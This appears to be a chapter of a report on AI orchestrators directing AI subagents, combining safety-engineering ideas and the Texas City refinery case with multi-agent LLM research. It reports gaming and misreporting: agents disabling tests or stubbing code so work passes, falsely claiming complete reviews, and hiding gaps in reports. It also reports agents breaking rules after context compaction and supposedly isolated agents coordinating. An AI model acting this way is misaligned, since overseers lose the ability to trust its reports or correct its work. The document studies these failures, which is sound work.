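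Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which operate dangerous technology for long periods with few accidents, make the opposing argument. They argue that front-line workers know details their superiors do not, and may have to work around "foolish" rules to keep a system safe. Leveson and colleagues question how well the examples generalise to complex, tightly connected systems. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and the aircraft carriers studied were operating in peacetime and could delay or divert planes. Front-line discretion may work less well in systems without such slack.

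Ontario had local buffers too. On 19 May, two days before the official warning, a care home in Walkerton decided to boil its water or use bottled water. The next day a utility employee anonymously told the emergency centre that water samples had failed their tests. But he knew about only some of the bad results, and the centre followed up his call by asking Stan Koebel, the utility's manager.

In Simcoe County, a local ministry manager learned in 1997 that some laboratories were not reporting unsafe water. He wrote to all seven laboratories that did this testing in the county, and at least one began to report. However, he did not alert neighbouring health units or his superiors, so the problem continued in the rest of the province. Elsewhere, a health inspector suggested that health units arrange to receive results directly from laboratories. The procedure in the guideline was failing, but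 officials at the health ministry rejected the idea because it would bypass that procedure.

Discretion has a cost, because subordinates who can refuse bad orders can also spoil good ones. Suppose the manager's order is wrong with probability p and gives all N subordinates the same instruction. They catch a fraction d of bad orders and wrongly depart from a fraction q of good ones. The expected number of errors is then

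N[p(1 − d) + (1 − p)q].

Discretion lowers the average number of errors only if pd is greater than (1 − p)q, where p is the share of orders that are bad, d is the share of bad orders that subordinates catch, and q is the share of good orders they spoil. If 1% of orders are bad and subordinates catch half of them, they must spoil fewer than about 1 in 200 good orders. If they spoil 1 in 100, the average rises from 10 errors to about 15, but on the worst day about 500 subordinates go wrong instead of 1,000. If 10% of orders are bad and subordinates still catch half, discretion lowers the average even when they spoil 1 good order in 20.

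Central direction should work better than local discretion when the jobs are similar, the manager knows something important that the subordinates do not, and accurate feedback lets the manager correct its mistakes quickly. Local discretion becomes more valuable as conditions vary more between sites and as bad orders become more common, especially if many simultaneous errors would do much more harm than the same number spread over time.

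An AI manager can lose this protection even when its subordinates are formally free to refuse. The calculation that showed a less severe worst day assumes that subordinates judge orders independently, so about half of them catch each bad one. If they are copies of one model working from the same briefing, they may all catch one bad order and all miss the next. The average number of failures would be the same, but on some days all 1,000 would go wrong.

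## AI orchestrators directing other AI agents

AI models that direct other AI models, often copies of themselves, already write software and run small businesses. According to Fortune (2026), the company Andon Labs gives each business it runs, including the shop Andon Market, a lead agent with subagents for procurement, customer messages and logistics.

### The orchestrator's loop

An orchestrator works through six steps and repeats them if the result isn't good enough. Its process model is mostly its context, the text it can take into account when it writes the next instruction.

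| Step | Control action | Feedback needed | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the task | A list of subtasks and their order | How the parts depend on each other | Splitting work that has to happen in sequence |
| Brief subagents | Written instructions | Questions about unclear points | Leaving out a requirement that the subagent then guesses |
| Grant tools | Permission to read, change or run things | A record of how agents used the tools | Letting agents interfere with each other |
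| Collect reports | A request for results | The results and the evidence for them | Receiving a report that omits a crucial fact |
| Judge completion | An order to accept, redo or stop | Tests that do not depend on the report | Accepting wrong or unfinished work |
| Merge results | A combined product | A test of the whole | Joining parts that work only separately |

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice and asks an orchestrator to fix the fault. The orchestrator tells one subagent to repair the payment page and another to repair the order database at the same time, although the right repair to one depends on the other. It doesn't tell them that some customers pay in two instalments, so one subagent blocks any second payment. Both subagents can change the same files, and one overwrites the other's work. One reports success without mentioning that it switched off a failing test.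 The orchestrator accepts the report because the remaining tests pass, then merges two repairs that conflict.

Orchestrators may also divide work without much regard to feedback. People often justify delegation by saying that an agent's context fills up. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, tested this on 743,819 tool calls by deployed agents. Delegation became slightly less likely as the context grew, with the odds falling by about 3% for each doubling in its length. Agents mostly decided whether to delegate in the first rounds of a session, when they knew least about the task.

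### What went wrong in 1,642 runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) analyses records of 1,642 runs by seven multi-agent systems on programming, mathematics and general tasks. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Six experts read about 150 of the records, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Three annotators then labelled 15 records and refined the definitions until they reached an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A language model labelled the full collection. In a test, 94% of its labels matched the experts', but it missed 23% of the failures they had marked.

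| Category | Share of all failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

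The failures can also be grouped according to the orchestrator's loop. Not knowing when to stop, stopping too early and the two kinds of poor checking all concern the judgement that work is complete, and together they make up 35.9% of the failures. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) uses the original three categories to place checks on the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the joint result.

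In one run, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent had read the app's instructions, which required a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it reported only that the credentials were wrong and asked for the correct ones. It left out the phone number requirement, which would have corrected the supervisor's process model. The supervisor didn't ask what kind of username the app required, and the agents kept failing to log in.

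ChatDev, one of the seven systems, imitates a software company, with agents acting as its officers. Its chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, which contributed to a 9.4% increase in task success.

The paper concludes that failures often come from how people design multi-agent systems, and not only from the limits of the models. Its category names make this conclusion look stronger than it is. "System design" includes agents that repeat steps or disobey instructions, and a better model may do both less often. The models were also from the GPT-4o generation, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current systems fail.

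*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) offers some support for their conclusion. Using the same categories, it compares three small language models before and after training to share information. The proportion of conversations with a coordination failure fell from 67.8% to 62.0%, and the proportion with a verification or stopping failure fell from 58.8% to 53.5%. The proportion with a system-design failure was almost unchanged, at 88.2% before training and 88.3% after. But the training rewarded agents for sharing information, so there was little reason to expect design failures to fall.

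Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that each keep private information and may serve different people. Some failures from the shared setting, such as losing the shared conversation history, cannot occur there. Others, such as failing to ask for clarification, become worse, and new ones appear, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability.

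### How often a brief goes wrong

Rong He reused 1,012 of the 1,642 records and estimated that 6.1% of handoffs between agents go off target. The original labels apply to whole runs, so the estimate comes from counting the handoffs in each run and comparing runs of different lengths.

If q is the chance that one brief goes wrong, and briefs fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in h handoffs is

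1 − (1 − q)^h.

ChatDev's runs had a median of 14 handoffs. If each handoff has a 6.1% chance of failing (q), a run of that length has a 59% chance of at least one failure. This is close to the 62% of ChatDev runs that show misalignment between agents according to Cemri and colleagues' labels, but it does not independently confirm the estimate of q, which was partly based on these runs.

Even a low failure rate per brief can make most long jobs fail if nobody catches the errors. However, almost all the evidence that failures rise with the number of handoffs comes from one system, Magentic-One. Runs that go wrong may also produce more handoffs as the agents try to recover, which would make each brief look riskier than it is.

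### Teams with and without an orchestrator

The ChatDev change cannot show whether having an orchestrator is better than having none. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent team, agents worked alone and software joined their answers without comparing them. Agents in the decentralised team debated with each other. The centralised team had an orchestrator that assigned work and checked the answers, and the hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct discussion between subagents. Kim and colleagues matched the tools, prompts and total computing budgets, and ran 260 combinations of arrangement, model and benchmark.

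| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues define the amplification factor of 17.2 as a measure of the extra computation that coordination failures cause, which they estimate from the text the agents produced. It does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, centralised teams 54% and single agents 53%. The factor also did not predict success once the researchers controlled for the other variables they measured.

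Teams with an orchestrator therefore did much better than teams with no checking, but on average no better than a single agent. Decentralised teams also did much better than independent ones, so the benefit probably came from checking rather than from hierarchy itself. The orchestrator was particularly good at preventing agents from overlooking facts they already had. These errors occurred at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline.

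The averages combine tasks with very different results. On financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time and single agents 34.9%. One subagent could read news about a merger while another read company filings and a third studied the effect on operations. On a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, centralised teams succeeded 28.2% of the time and single agents 56.8%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, the orchestrator assigned the recipe to one subagent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up the budget.

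Adding agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks that a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the time. This finding held up better than the study's others under stricter statistical tests. If it also applies to newer models, orchestration is a poor choice for jobs that one agent does well, at least under a fixed budget.

Results from one web-research benchmark are evidence against the idea that the orchestrator's mistakes matter most. For all three model makers, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents beat teams with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents even beat a team in which every model was strong, by 42% to 32%. Capable subagents may be able to recover from poor instructions. But this is only one benchmark, and it scores answers as right or wrong without measuring how much harm the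 orchestrator's errors caused when they went uncorrected.

### A supervisor with the same blind spots

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked Claudius into discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius. Cash set targets, such as making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back through a chat channel. Cash also announced that all financial decisions needed its approval and that margins could not fall below 50%.

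Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale rather than part of it, as a discount does.

On balance, the supervisor, Cash, relaxed the limits it was meant to enforce. It restricted discounts, the most visible form of generosity, but allowed more costly forms in their place. A limit on the total value given away would have covered all of them. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the approved requests were reasonable, so the approval rate alone cannot show how many errors Cash missed.

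The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic thought this may have been in spite of Cash. The project was not a controlled test, because Claudius also received newer models, better tools and new instructions, and the staff grew tired of asking for deals. Anthropic found that it helped more to make Claudius follow a procedure of researching prices and delivery times before quoting them. A separate agent that designed and ordered merchandise also did well, perhaps because its job was clearly different from Claudius's.

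Anthropic attributes many of Cash's weaknesses to the fact that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model. When an engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, neither agent objected, although a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The plan stopped only when another staff member pointed out the law.

The agents could also lose track of who was in charge, which limits how much a supervisor can enforce. During a vote on the chief executive's name, a man named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for that name, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to restore Cash. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later tested the shop in their newsroom. In one reporter's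 account, published by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock and the journalists staged a "boardroom coup" against Cash.

### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

A project to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, went much better. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. He used about 50 automated workflows in Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, with up to 64 agents at a time. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

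In most workflows, one agent wrote or fixed code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the proposed change but not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. Sumner chose this arrangement because he thinks an agent that has written code tends to favour accepting it, as a human author might.

Before the main work, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust. All the agents would follow it, so a mistake could have spread to 1,448 files. Reviewing agents checked the guide for conflicts, and Sumner read it himself and tried the process on three files first.

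The first full run still went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded other agents' changes. Nobody had planned any communication between the agents, but they affected each other through the shared files. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated, which suggests that the actual hierarchy may differ from the one engineers design.

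Sumner had the workflow forbid the commands that caused the trouble. When some tests later threatened to use up the computer's memory, he decided written instructions were not enough. He used the operating system to limit memory and processing power, though the machine still crashed several times. In another false start, he asked the agents to get the code to compile, and some did so by replacing the difficult functions with empty placeholders. He then gave the reviewers a stricter rule, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

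Even after two reviewers had checked every line, none of the program worked. Reorganising the code to remove circular dependencies revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents fixed in parallel. Bun's test suite, which contains about a million checks, is written in a third language, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new versions. He merged the new code once every test passed on all six types of computer he was targeting, and he checked that the tests had really run.

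The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, Rust removed a check from the finished program, as intended, but the check also contained a step the program needed. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and this is his own account of a single project. Willison (2026) provides some outside evidence that the result is in use. He found that his copy of Claude Code contained a version of Bun newer than any official release, and he took this as support for Sumner's statement that Claude Code now uses the Rust version.

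The case also provides little evidence of what an AI orchestrator could do alone. Sumner chose the goal, spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows, and had Claude rewrite them when they produced bad code. Much of the orchestration was a fixed loop that handed out files or errors, and there was a working program to copy. Few management jobs come with an exact description of the right result and so many ways to check it.

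### When an orchestrator contains errors

A calculation based on *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows how much depends on the quality of the orchestrator's checks. Suppose a job has n subtasks, subagents get each one wrong with probability p, and any error that survives spoils the result. If nobody checks the work, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If an orchestrator catches a fraction d of the errors, the probability of failure falls to

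1 − [1 − p(1 − d)]^n.

This leaves out the orchestrator's own mistakes. Suppose it also spoils the whole job with probability s, by dividing the work badly or briefing everyone wrongly. The probability of failure becomes

1 − (1 − s)[1 − p(1 − d)]^n.

The table shows the results for ten subtasks, each with a 5% chance of error.

| Arrangement | Errors caught (d) | Orchestrator's own failures (s) | Chance that the job fails |
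|---|---|---|---|
| No orchestrator | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Good checks, no mistakes of its own | 80% | 0 | 10% |
| Good checks, some mistakes of its own | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Poor checks, some mistakes of its own | 10% | 5% | 40% |

In the last row, the orchestrator catches so few errors that its own mistakes cancel the benefit. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* compares its model with Kim and colleagues' figures of 17.2 and 4.4, but those figures can't measure the same quantity as the model. In the model, n agents can multiply the chance of failure by at most n, and n was no more than four in Kim and colleagues' main experiments.

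The calculation also assumes that subagents' errors are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model, as the earlier calculation of shared errors showed. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models agree with each other almost completely and correct few errors, while smaller ones stay more independent. If so, d could fall as the individual agents improve. The Bun project suggests that copies can still catch many of each other's errors when the reviewer has a different task and cannot see the author's reasoning, but the remaining faults got past both the reviewing agents and the tests.

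A separate stage of work serves as a check only if it has to examine the evidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found anything substantial, and the team gave a confident answer.

Delegation can keep mistakes out of the orchestrator's context. As Rong He points out, a subagent's context disappears when its job ends, along with any mistakes that don't reach its report. The orchestrator's context lasts for the whole task, so an error that enters it can affect every later instruction. Short reports from subagents reduce this risk, but each extra layer of summary loses detail.

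An orchestrator is most likely to keep errors from spreading when subtasks are separable and it can test results against something other than the subagents' own reports. Errors are most likely to multiply when it gives many agents the same brief and judges their work by that brief. For example, if the brief for an online shop omits customers who pay in instalments, every subagent can follow it correctly and the orchestrator will have no reason to reject their work.

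## Summarized and aggregated feedback reaching an AI manager

Short reports from subagents keep an orchestrator's context small, but every report leaves something out, as do the reports that reach a human executive through several layers of staff. Leveson writes that a controller's process model can become inaccurate when feedback is incorrect, missing or delayed. Condensing feedback can make it incorrect or incomplete even when every subordinate reports honestly and on time.

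Higher levels still need condensed reports. Williamson (1967) gave an economic explanation in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. If a chief executive already spends all her time on ten plants and the company buys ten more, she can learn about the new plants only by giving up some detail about the old ones. An AI manager can take in far more text than she can, but its context and computing budget are also limited.

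Information can be lost in several ways as it moves upward, for example in the relief valve reports that reach the AI maintenance planner's superiors. Averaging replaces the condition of each valve with a figure for the whole plant. Selection leaves out tests that somebody thought unimportant. Rewording turns "passed at the second attempt" into "passed". With self-reporting, the only account of a test comes from the crew that did it.

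### What no later summary can restore

Information theory has a result about such chains, the data-processing inequality. Let X be the true state of the process, Y a report about it and Z a summary of the report. If whoever wrote Z knew nothing about X except what was in Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. By this measure, a summary cannot hold more information about the process than the report it came from.

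For example, suppose a relief valve is equally likely to work or to be stuck. A perfectly reliable report would supply one bit of information about its state. A technician whose reports are right 90% of the time supplies about 0.53 bits. If a clerk then copies the result into a summary and gets it right 90% of the time, the summary matches the valve's true state only 82% of the time and supplies about 0.32 bits. No manager, however intelligent, can recover the lost 0.21 bits from the summary alone.

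The inequality holds only if the clerk works from the technician's report alone. If the clerk also walked past the valve and saw it leaking, the summary can contain more information than the report, because the clerk has added a second source. The same reasoning supports independent reporting channels. The inequality limits what a summary contains, not what a reader learns from it, so a manager too busy to read 10,000 pages may learn more from a good one-page summary.

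### Loss across four levels

Williamson defined control as the fraction α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. He assumed that losses of control compound from level to level, so in a hierarchy with n levels the top level's control over the bottom is α^(n − 1). He applied this reasoning to data going up as well as to instructions going down.

Suppose each of four levels passes up 80% of the safety-relevant detail it receives. About 41% (0.8⁴) then reaches the top. The 80% is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that every level removes more detail. If all four levels omit the same kind of detail, the first level removes all of it and 80% still reaches the top.

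Williamson based his assumption partly on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or a drawing along a chain. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes one case in which 18 people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous version, and the result was recognisably a cat. Participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important, so a manager can't judge a report by how confident its author is.

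The economists Marris and Mueller built a model in which effective monitoring lets an organisation grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the model, arguing that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original. Their objection holds when a supervisor only rereads a report, but inspecting the valve it describes gives the supervisor new information.

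AI managers could reduce these losses by removing levels. A hierarchy with N workers at the bottom and s subordinates per manager has log_s N + 1 levels. With 10,000 workers and ten subordinates per manager, there are five levels and four upward reports, so 41% of the detail reaches the top if each report keeps 80%. If each manager could supervise 100 subordinates, there would be three levels and two reports, and 64% would reach the top. But a manager with ten times as many subordinates has less attention for each. The flatter hierarchy loses its advantage if each report keeps less than about 64% of the detail, since 0.64² is also about 41%.

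### An average of two incidents

Some figures pass through many levels unchanged and still mislead the manager who receives them. Suppose a company has 20 sites, and last year 19 of them had one incident each while the other had 21. The average is two per site, the same as if every site had two. Anyone who sees only the average will think that all 20 sites are fairly safe, and cannot tell from it which site had 21 incidents, or even that such a site exists.

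The average number of incidents per site can fall while one site becomes more dangerous. Suppose each of 20 sites has two incidents in one year, and the next year 19 sites have one each and the last has 11. The average falls from 2 to 1.5, and a manager who is rewarded for lowering it gets a bonus.

Reporting the worst site next to the average would solve this problem. It would not help if the incidents differ in kind, because a site with one ruptured vessel may be in more danger than one with 21 sprained ankles. Someone also has to decide what counts as an incident before adding up the total, and that decision proved very important at one refinery.

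### The injury rate at Texas City

BP judged safety at its Texas City refinery largely by the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. BP's version of this rate counted a death the same as an injury, according to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents. In July 2004, eight months before the explosion that the CSB investigated, the refinery's managers told the head of BP's refining division that the rate was the "best ever".

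The injury rate was useful for tracking falls and similar mishaps, which cause most workplace injuries, but it was the wrong measure of explosion risk. Explosions are rare and have other causes, such as corroded pipes and broken instruments. If a plant's yearly chance of an explosion rises from 1% to 5%, it will still have no explosion in 95 years out of 100 on average, and its injury rate in those years may look excellent.

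Other figures were getting worse. CSB found that the number of times hazardous material escaped from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The share of process-safety tasks completed on time fell from 95% to 79%, and the manager responsible said the decline followed a decision to drop this measure from the bonus formula.

Safety information became even less accurate as people selected and reworded it. The regular safety reports to BP's executives and board left out the refinery's three major accidents of 2004. Executives heard about the fatal accidents in a separate presentation, but it described the problem mainly as workers not following rules and tolerating too much personal risk, even though two of the three major accidents involved process safety. At the refinery, the unit that later exploded had already had eight dangerous releases from the same stack. Staff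 recorded five of them as environmental releases and did not record the other three, and BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. According to the refinery's own 2005 plan, the site was not reporting every incident because people feared the consequences.

Senior BP executives had accurate feedback about the danger at Texas City but relied on misleading injury rates instead. Consultants surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 and found an exceptional fear of a catastrophic accident. Workers said managers were "too worried about seat belts". The executives saw the main findings in February 2005. According to the CSB, a BP vice-president said they had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved.

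The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) similarly found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety at all five of its American refineries, as Izundu reported. Leveson sat on the panel, so her account of Texas City and the panel's are not independent.

An AI manager with the same dashboard could make the same mistake, and might make it more consistently if its goal were to lower the injury rate. The Texas City case can't show how likely that is, because the managers who misread the figures were human. The evidence on AI systems comes from experiments on the reports they write and read.

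### Summaries written by language models

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether models make findings sound broader than they are. They had ten models produce 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the quantities ("patients benefit" in place of "62% of the patients benefited"), moved from the past tense to the present, or turned a result into a recommendation. In a plant, the first two changes would turn "the seals held in 38 of the 40 pumps we tested" into "the seals hold".

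The odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When the researchers simply asked ChatGPT-4o to summarize them, 65 of the summaries had one, and when they told it to avoid inaccuracies, 80 did. Across the models, asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common.

Summaries by three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the abstracts in how often they drew broad conclusions, while the odds of a broad conclusion were 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3 as for the abstracts. In a comparison with expert summaries from a medical digest, the odds were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts. That comparison included only GPT models and DeepSeek, so it omitted the models that had done best.

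Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broad conclusions, and a broad conclusion can be true. All the models in the study date from March 2025 or earlier. The study is better evidence that a fluent summary can leave out the source's qualifications, and that asking for accuracy may not help, than of how often current models leave them out.

Repeated rewriting adds to the distortion. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes experiments in which models repeatedly translated a text, each time starting from the previous output, in chains that varied the languages and the models. Errors built up, as they had in Bartlett's experiments. Tighter instructions and a lower temperature, which makes a model's output less random, reduced the distortion but did not remove it. An AI manager that receives a summary of a summary should therefore be able to see how many times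 the text has been rewritten.

### Rules that disappear from an agent's context

AI managers also summarise their own context, which engineers call compaction. When an agent's context is nearly full, the software around it usually prompts the model to summarise the work so far, discards the rest and continues from the summary. Because an orchestrator's context is most of its process model, compaction can change what the orchestrator takes to be true even when nothing new has happened in the process it manages.

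*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined what is lost when an agent's context is summarized, or compacted, using four models on long tasks. In one task, agents had to recreate a program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet and don't base the new program on the old one. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and after ten compactions about two were missing. In records of real sessions between developers and coding agents, instructions on how to work and what to leave alone disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

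Yet for the two models with the largest contexts for which the comparison was informative, performance scores were nearly the same whether compaction happened early or late. The agents could reread their work because it was saved in files, but the rules existed only in the discarded text. A manager who judged these agents by their scores would have seen no problem, much as BP's executives saw none in the injury rate. The rule-loss results come from only two programs, with two runs for each arrangement, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

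Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents break rules after their context is compacted into a summary. Across seven models and 1,323 trials, agents never broke the rules while the full text was in context, but broke them in 30% of trials after compaction. All of these violations occurred when the summary omitted the rule, at a rate of 38%. The effect was 8.3 times as large for an organisation's own policies as for general safety norms. This is a problem for an AI manager because constraints such as "keep one tested relief valve on every vessel" are local policies that a model is unlikely to have learned in training. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) warns that agents may also skip verification steps that users required, giving the example of an agent handling an email inbox.

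Chen also found that copying the rule word for word into the new context, which added about 47 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), brought violations back to zero in the main experiment. This works because someone knows in advance that the rule matters, so it can't protect a small clue about a failing pump whose importance nobody has recognised yet.

### Agents' reports on their own work

A subagent usually reports on its own performance. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely such reports match the record. The study gave 12 models five review jobs, such as checking a payments program before release or vetting a set of mathematical proofs, and recorded every file the agents opened. A file counted as covered if the agent saw at least one line that appeared nowhere else.

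Even by this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, with 52.8% claiming a complete review and another 27.5% not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

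Another 1,200 runs tested delegation by requiring or forbidding subagents. Requiring them led to more complete reviews, but when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the final report concealed this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that one of its models can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. So an orchestrator may improve the work without improving the feedback its own superior receives.

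The jobs were deliberately demanding because easier ones did not reliably produce the problem, so the percentages don't apply to all agent work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate in real sessions. Of 435 reports from everyday software development, 37% contained a false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. One agent reported that it had fixed a program's missing database tables. Its code ran but discarded every instruction to create a table, and the user discovered this only when the same errors came back.

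Scientific work has similar problems. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) studies wrongly attributed numbers in papers by AI research agents. It cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases the benchmark's researchers inspected.

None of this requires an intention to deceive. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward a report that looks complete over one that admits a gap, though they did not test this explanation. If they are right, the incentive would resemble the one at Texas City, where people had reasons not to report bad news.

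### An AI manager that reads the raw records

Human executives rely on summaries because they can't read everything, but an AI manager might avoid these problems by reading every maintenance log from every plant instead of the averages. By the data-processing inequality, the original records contain at least as much information as any summary of them.

The Texas City refinery accident gives the reply some support. For five years, the refinery's computers had recorded the liquid level each time operators started the tower that later overflowed. In more than three-quarters of those start-ups, the level rose above the instrument's range. Operators did not report this, and managers did not check the records. A system that read every record could have found the pattern in minutes.

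Raw records can also be wrong. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid in the tower was 158 feet deep, but the instrument showed 7.9 feet. An AI manager that trusted the instrument would have been as mistaken as the operators. It might have done better by comparing the flow of liquid into the tower with the flow out, which the operators' display did not make easy. Its advantage would then come from combining separate sources rather than reading one more closely.

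Access to records doesn't guarantee that an agent will read them. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents left files unopened in two-thirds of runs and read every line in only 19%, even though all the files for each job fitted into every model's context. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to a file before each compaction, so that agents could look up anything the summary had lost. This didn't improve any model's performance, and one model did worse on one of the benchmarks.

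The most favourable evidence comes from an AI checker that Yang and colleagues built to compare agents' reports with the underlying records. It reached 93% on a score that combines missed problems and false alarms. Given the same records but only a general request to find unfaithful claims, the same model scored about 13 points lower. This suggests that an AI manager needs a procedure for using raw records as well as access to them. Checking a particular claim is also easier than noticing a danger that nobody has mentioned.

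A convincing test of an AI manager would have to examine the orders it gives. Researchers could take a facility's full records, add evidence of a few dangerous conditions that an ordinary summary would omit, and let the manager decide what to inspect, repair or shut down. They would compare its decisions with those it makes from the summary alone and with those of experienced human managers. They would then remove the added evidence and run the test again. If the orders stayed the same, the manager had not been using that evidence. Smyth and colleagues validated their planted defects in a similar way, confirming that a model reported a defect when it saw the relevant files and stopped reporting it once they removed it.

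The test would need to count false alarms, since a manager that shut down every plant would catch every danger. It would also need records much larger than one context can hold, so that the manager has to choose what to read. Researchers can only plant dangers they can imagine, so they should also replay records from real plants in the years before an accident, alongside records from similar plants that had no accident. These accidents would have to be absent from the model's training data, which rules out Texas City.

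## When managers decide faster than feedback arrives

Even an AI manager that reads every raw record has to wait to see the effects of its decisions. If it changes an inspection schedule on Monday, the records may contain nothing useful about the change for weeks. Engineers deal with this problem through time-scale separation, in which each higher level changes its commands much more slowly than the level below responds and reports. Human hierarchies often have some separation without anyone designing it, because executives meet monthly and set budgets yearly. An AI manager can revise its orders every few seconds, so somebody has to build the separation in.

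### Why upper levels usually move more slowly

Industrial plants use time-scale separation in cascade control, where one controller sets the target for another. Technocrazed's *Cascade control* gives the example of a dryer. The lower controller moves a steam valve to keep the air entering the dryer at a set temperature. The upper controller measures the temperature at the other end and, like an AI manager, sets the lower controller's target instead of moving the valve itself. If colder air comes in, the lower controller can correct the temperature before the change affects the upper controller's readings.

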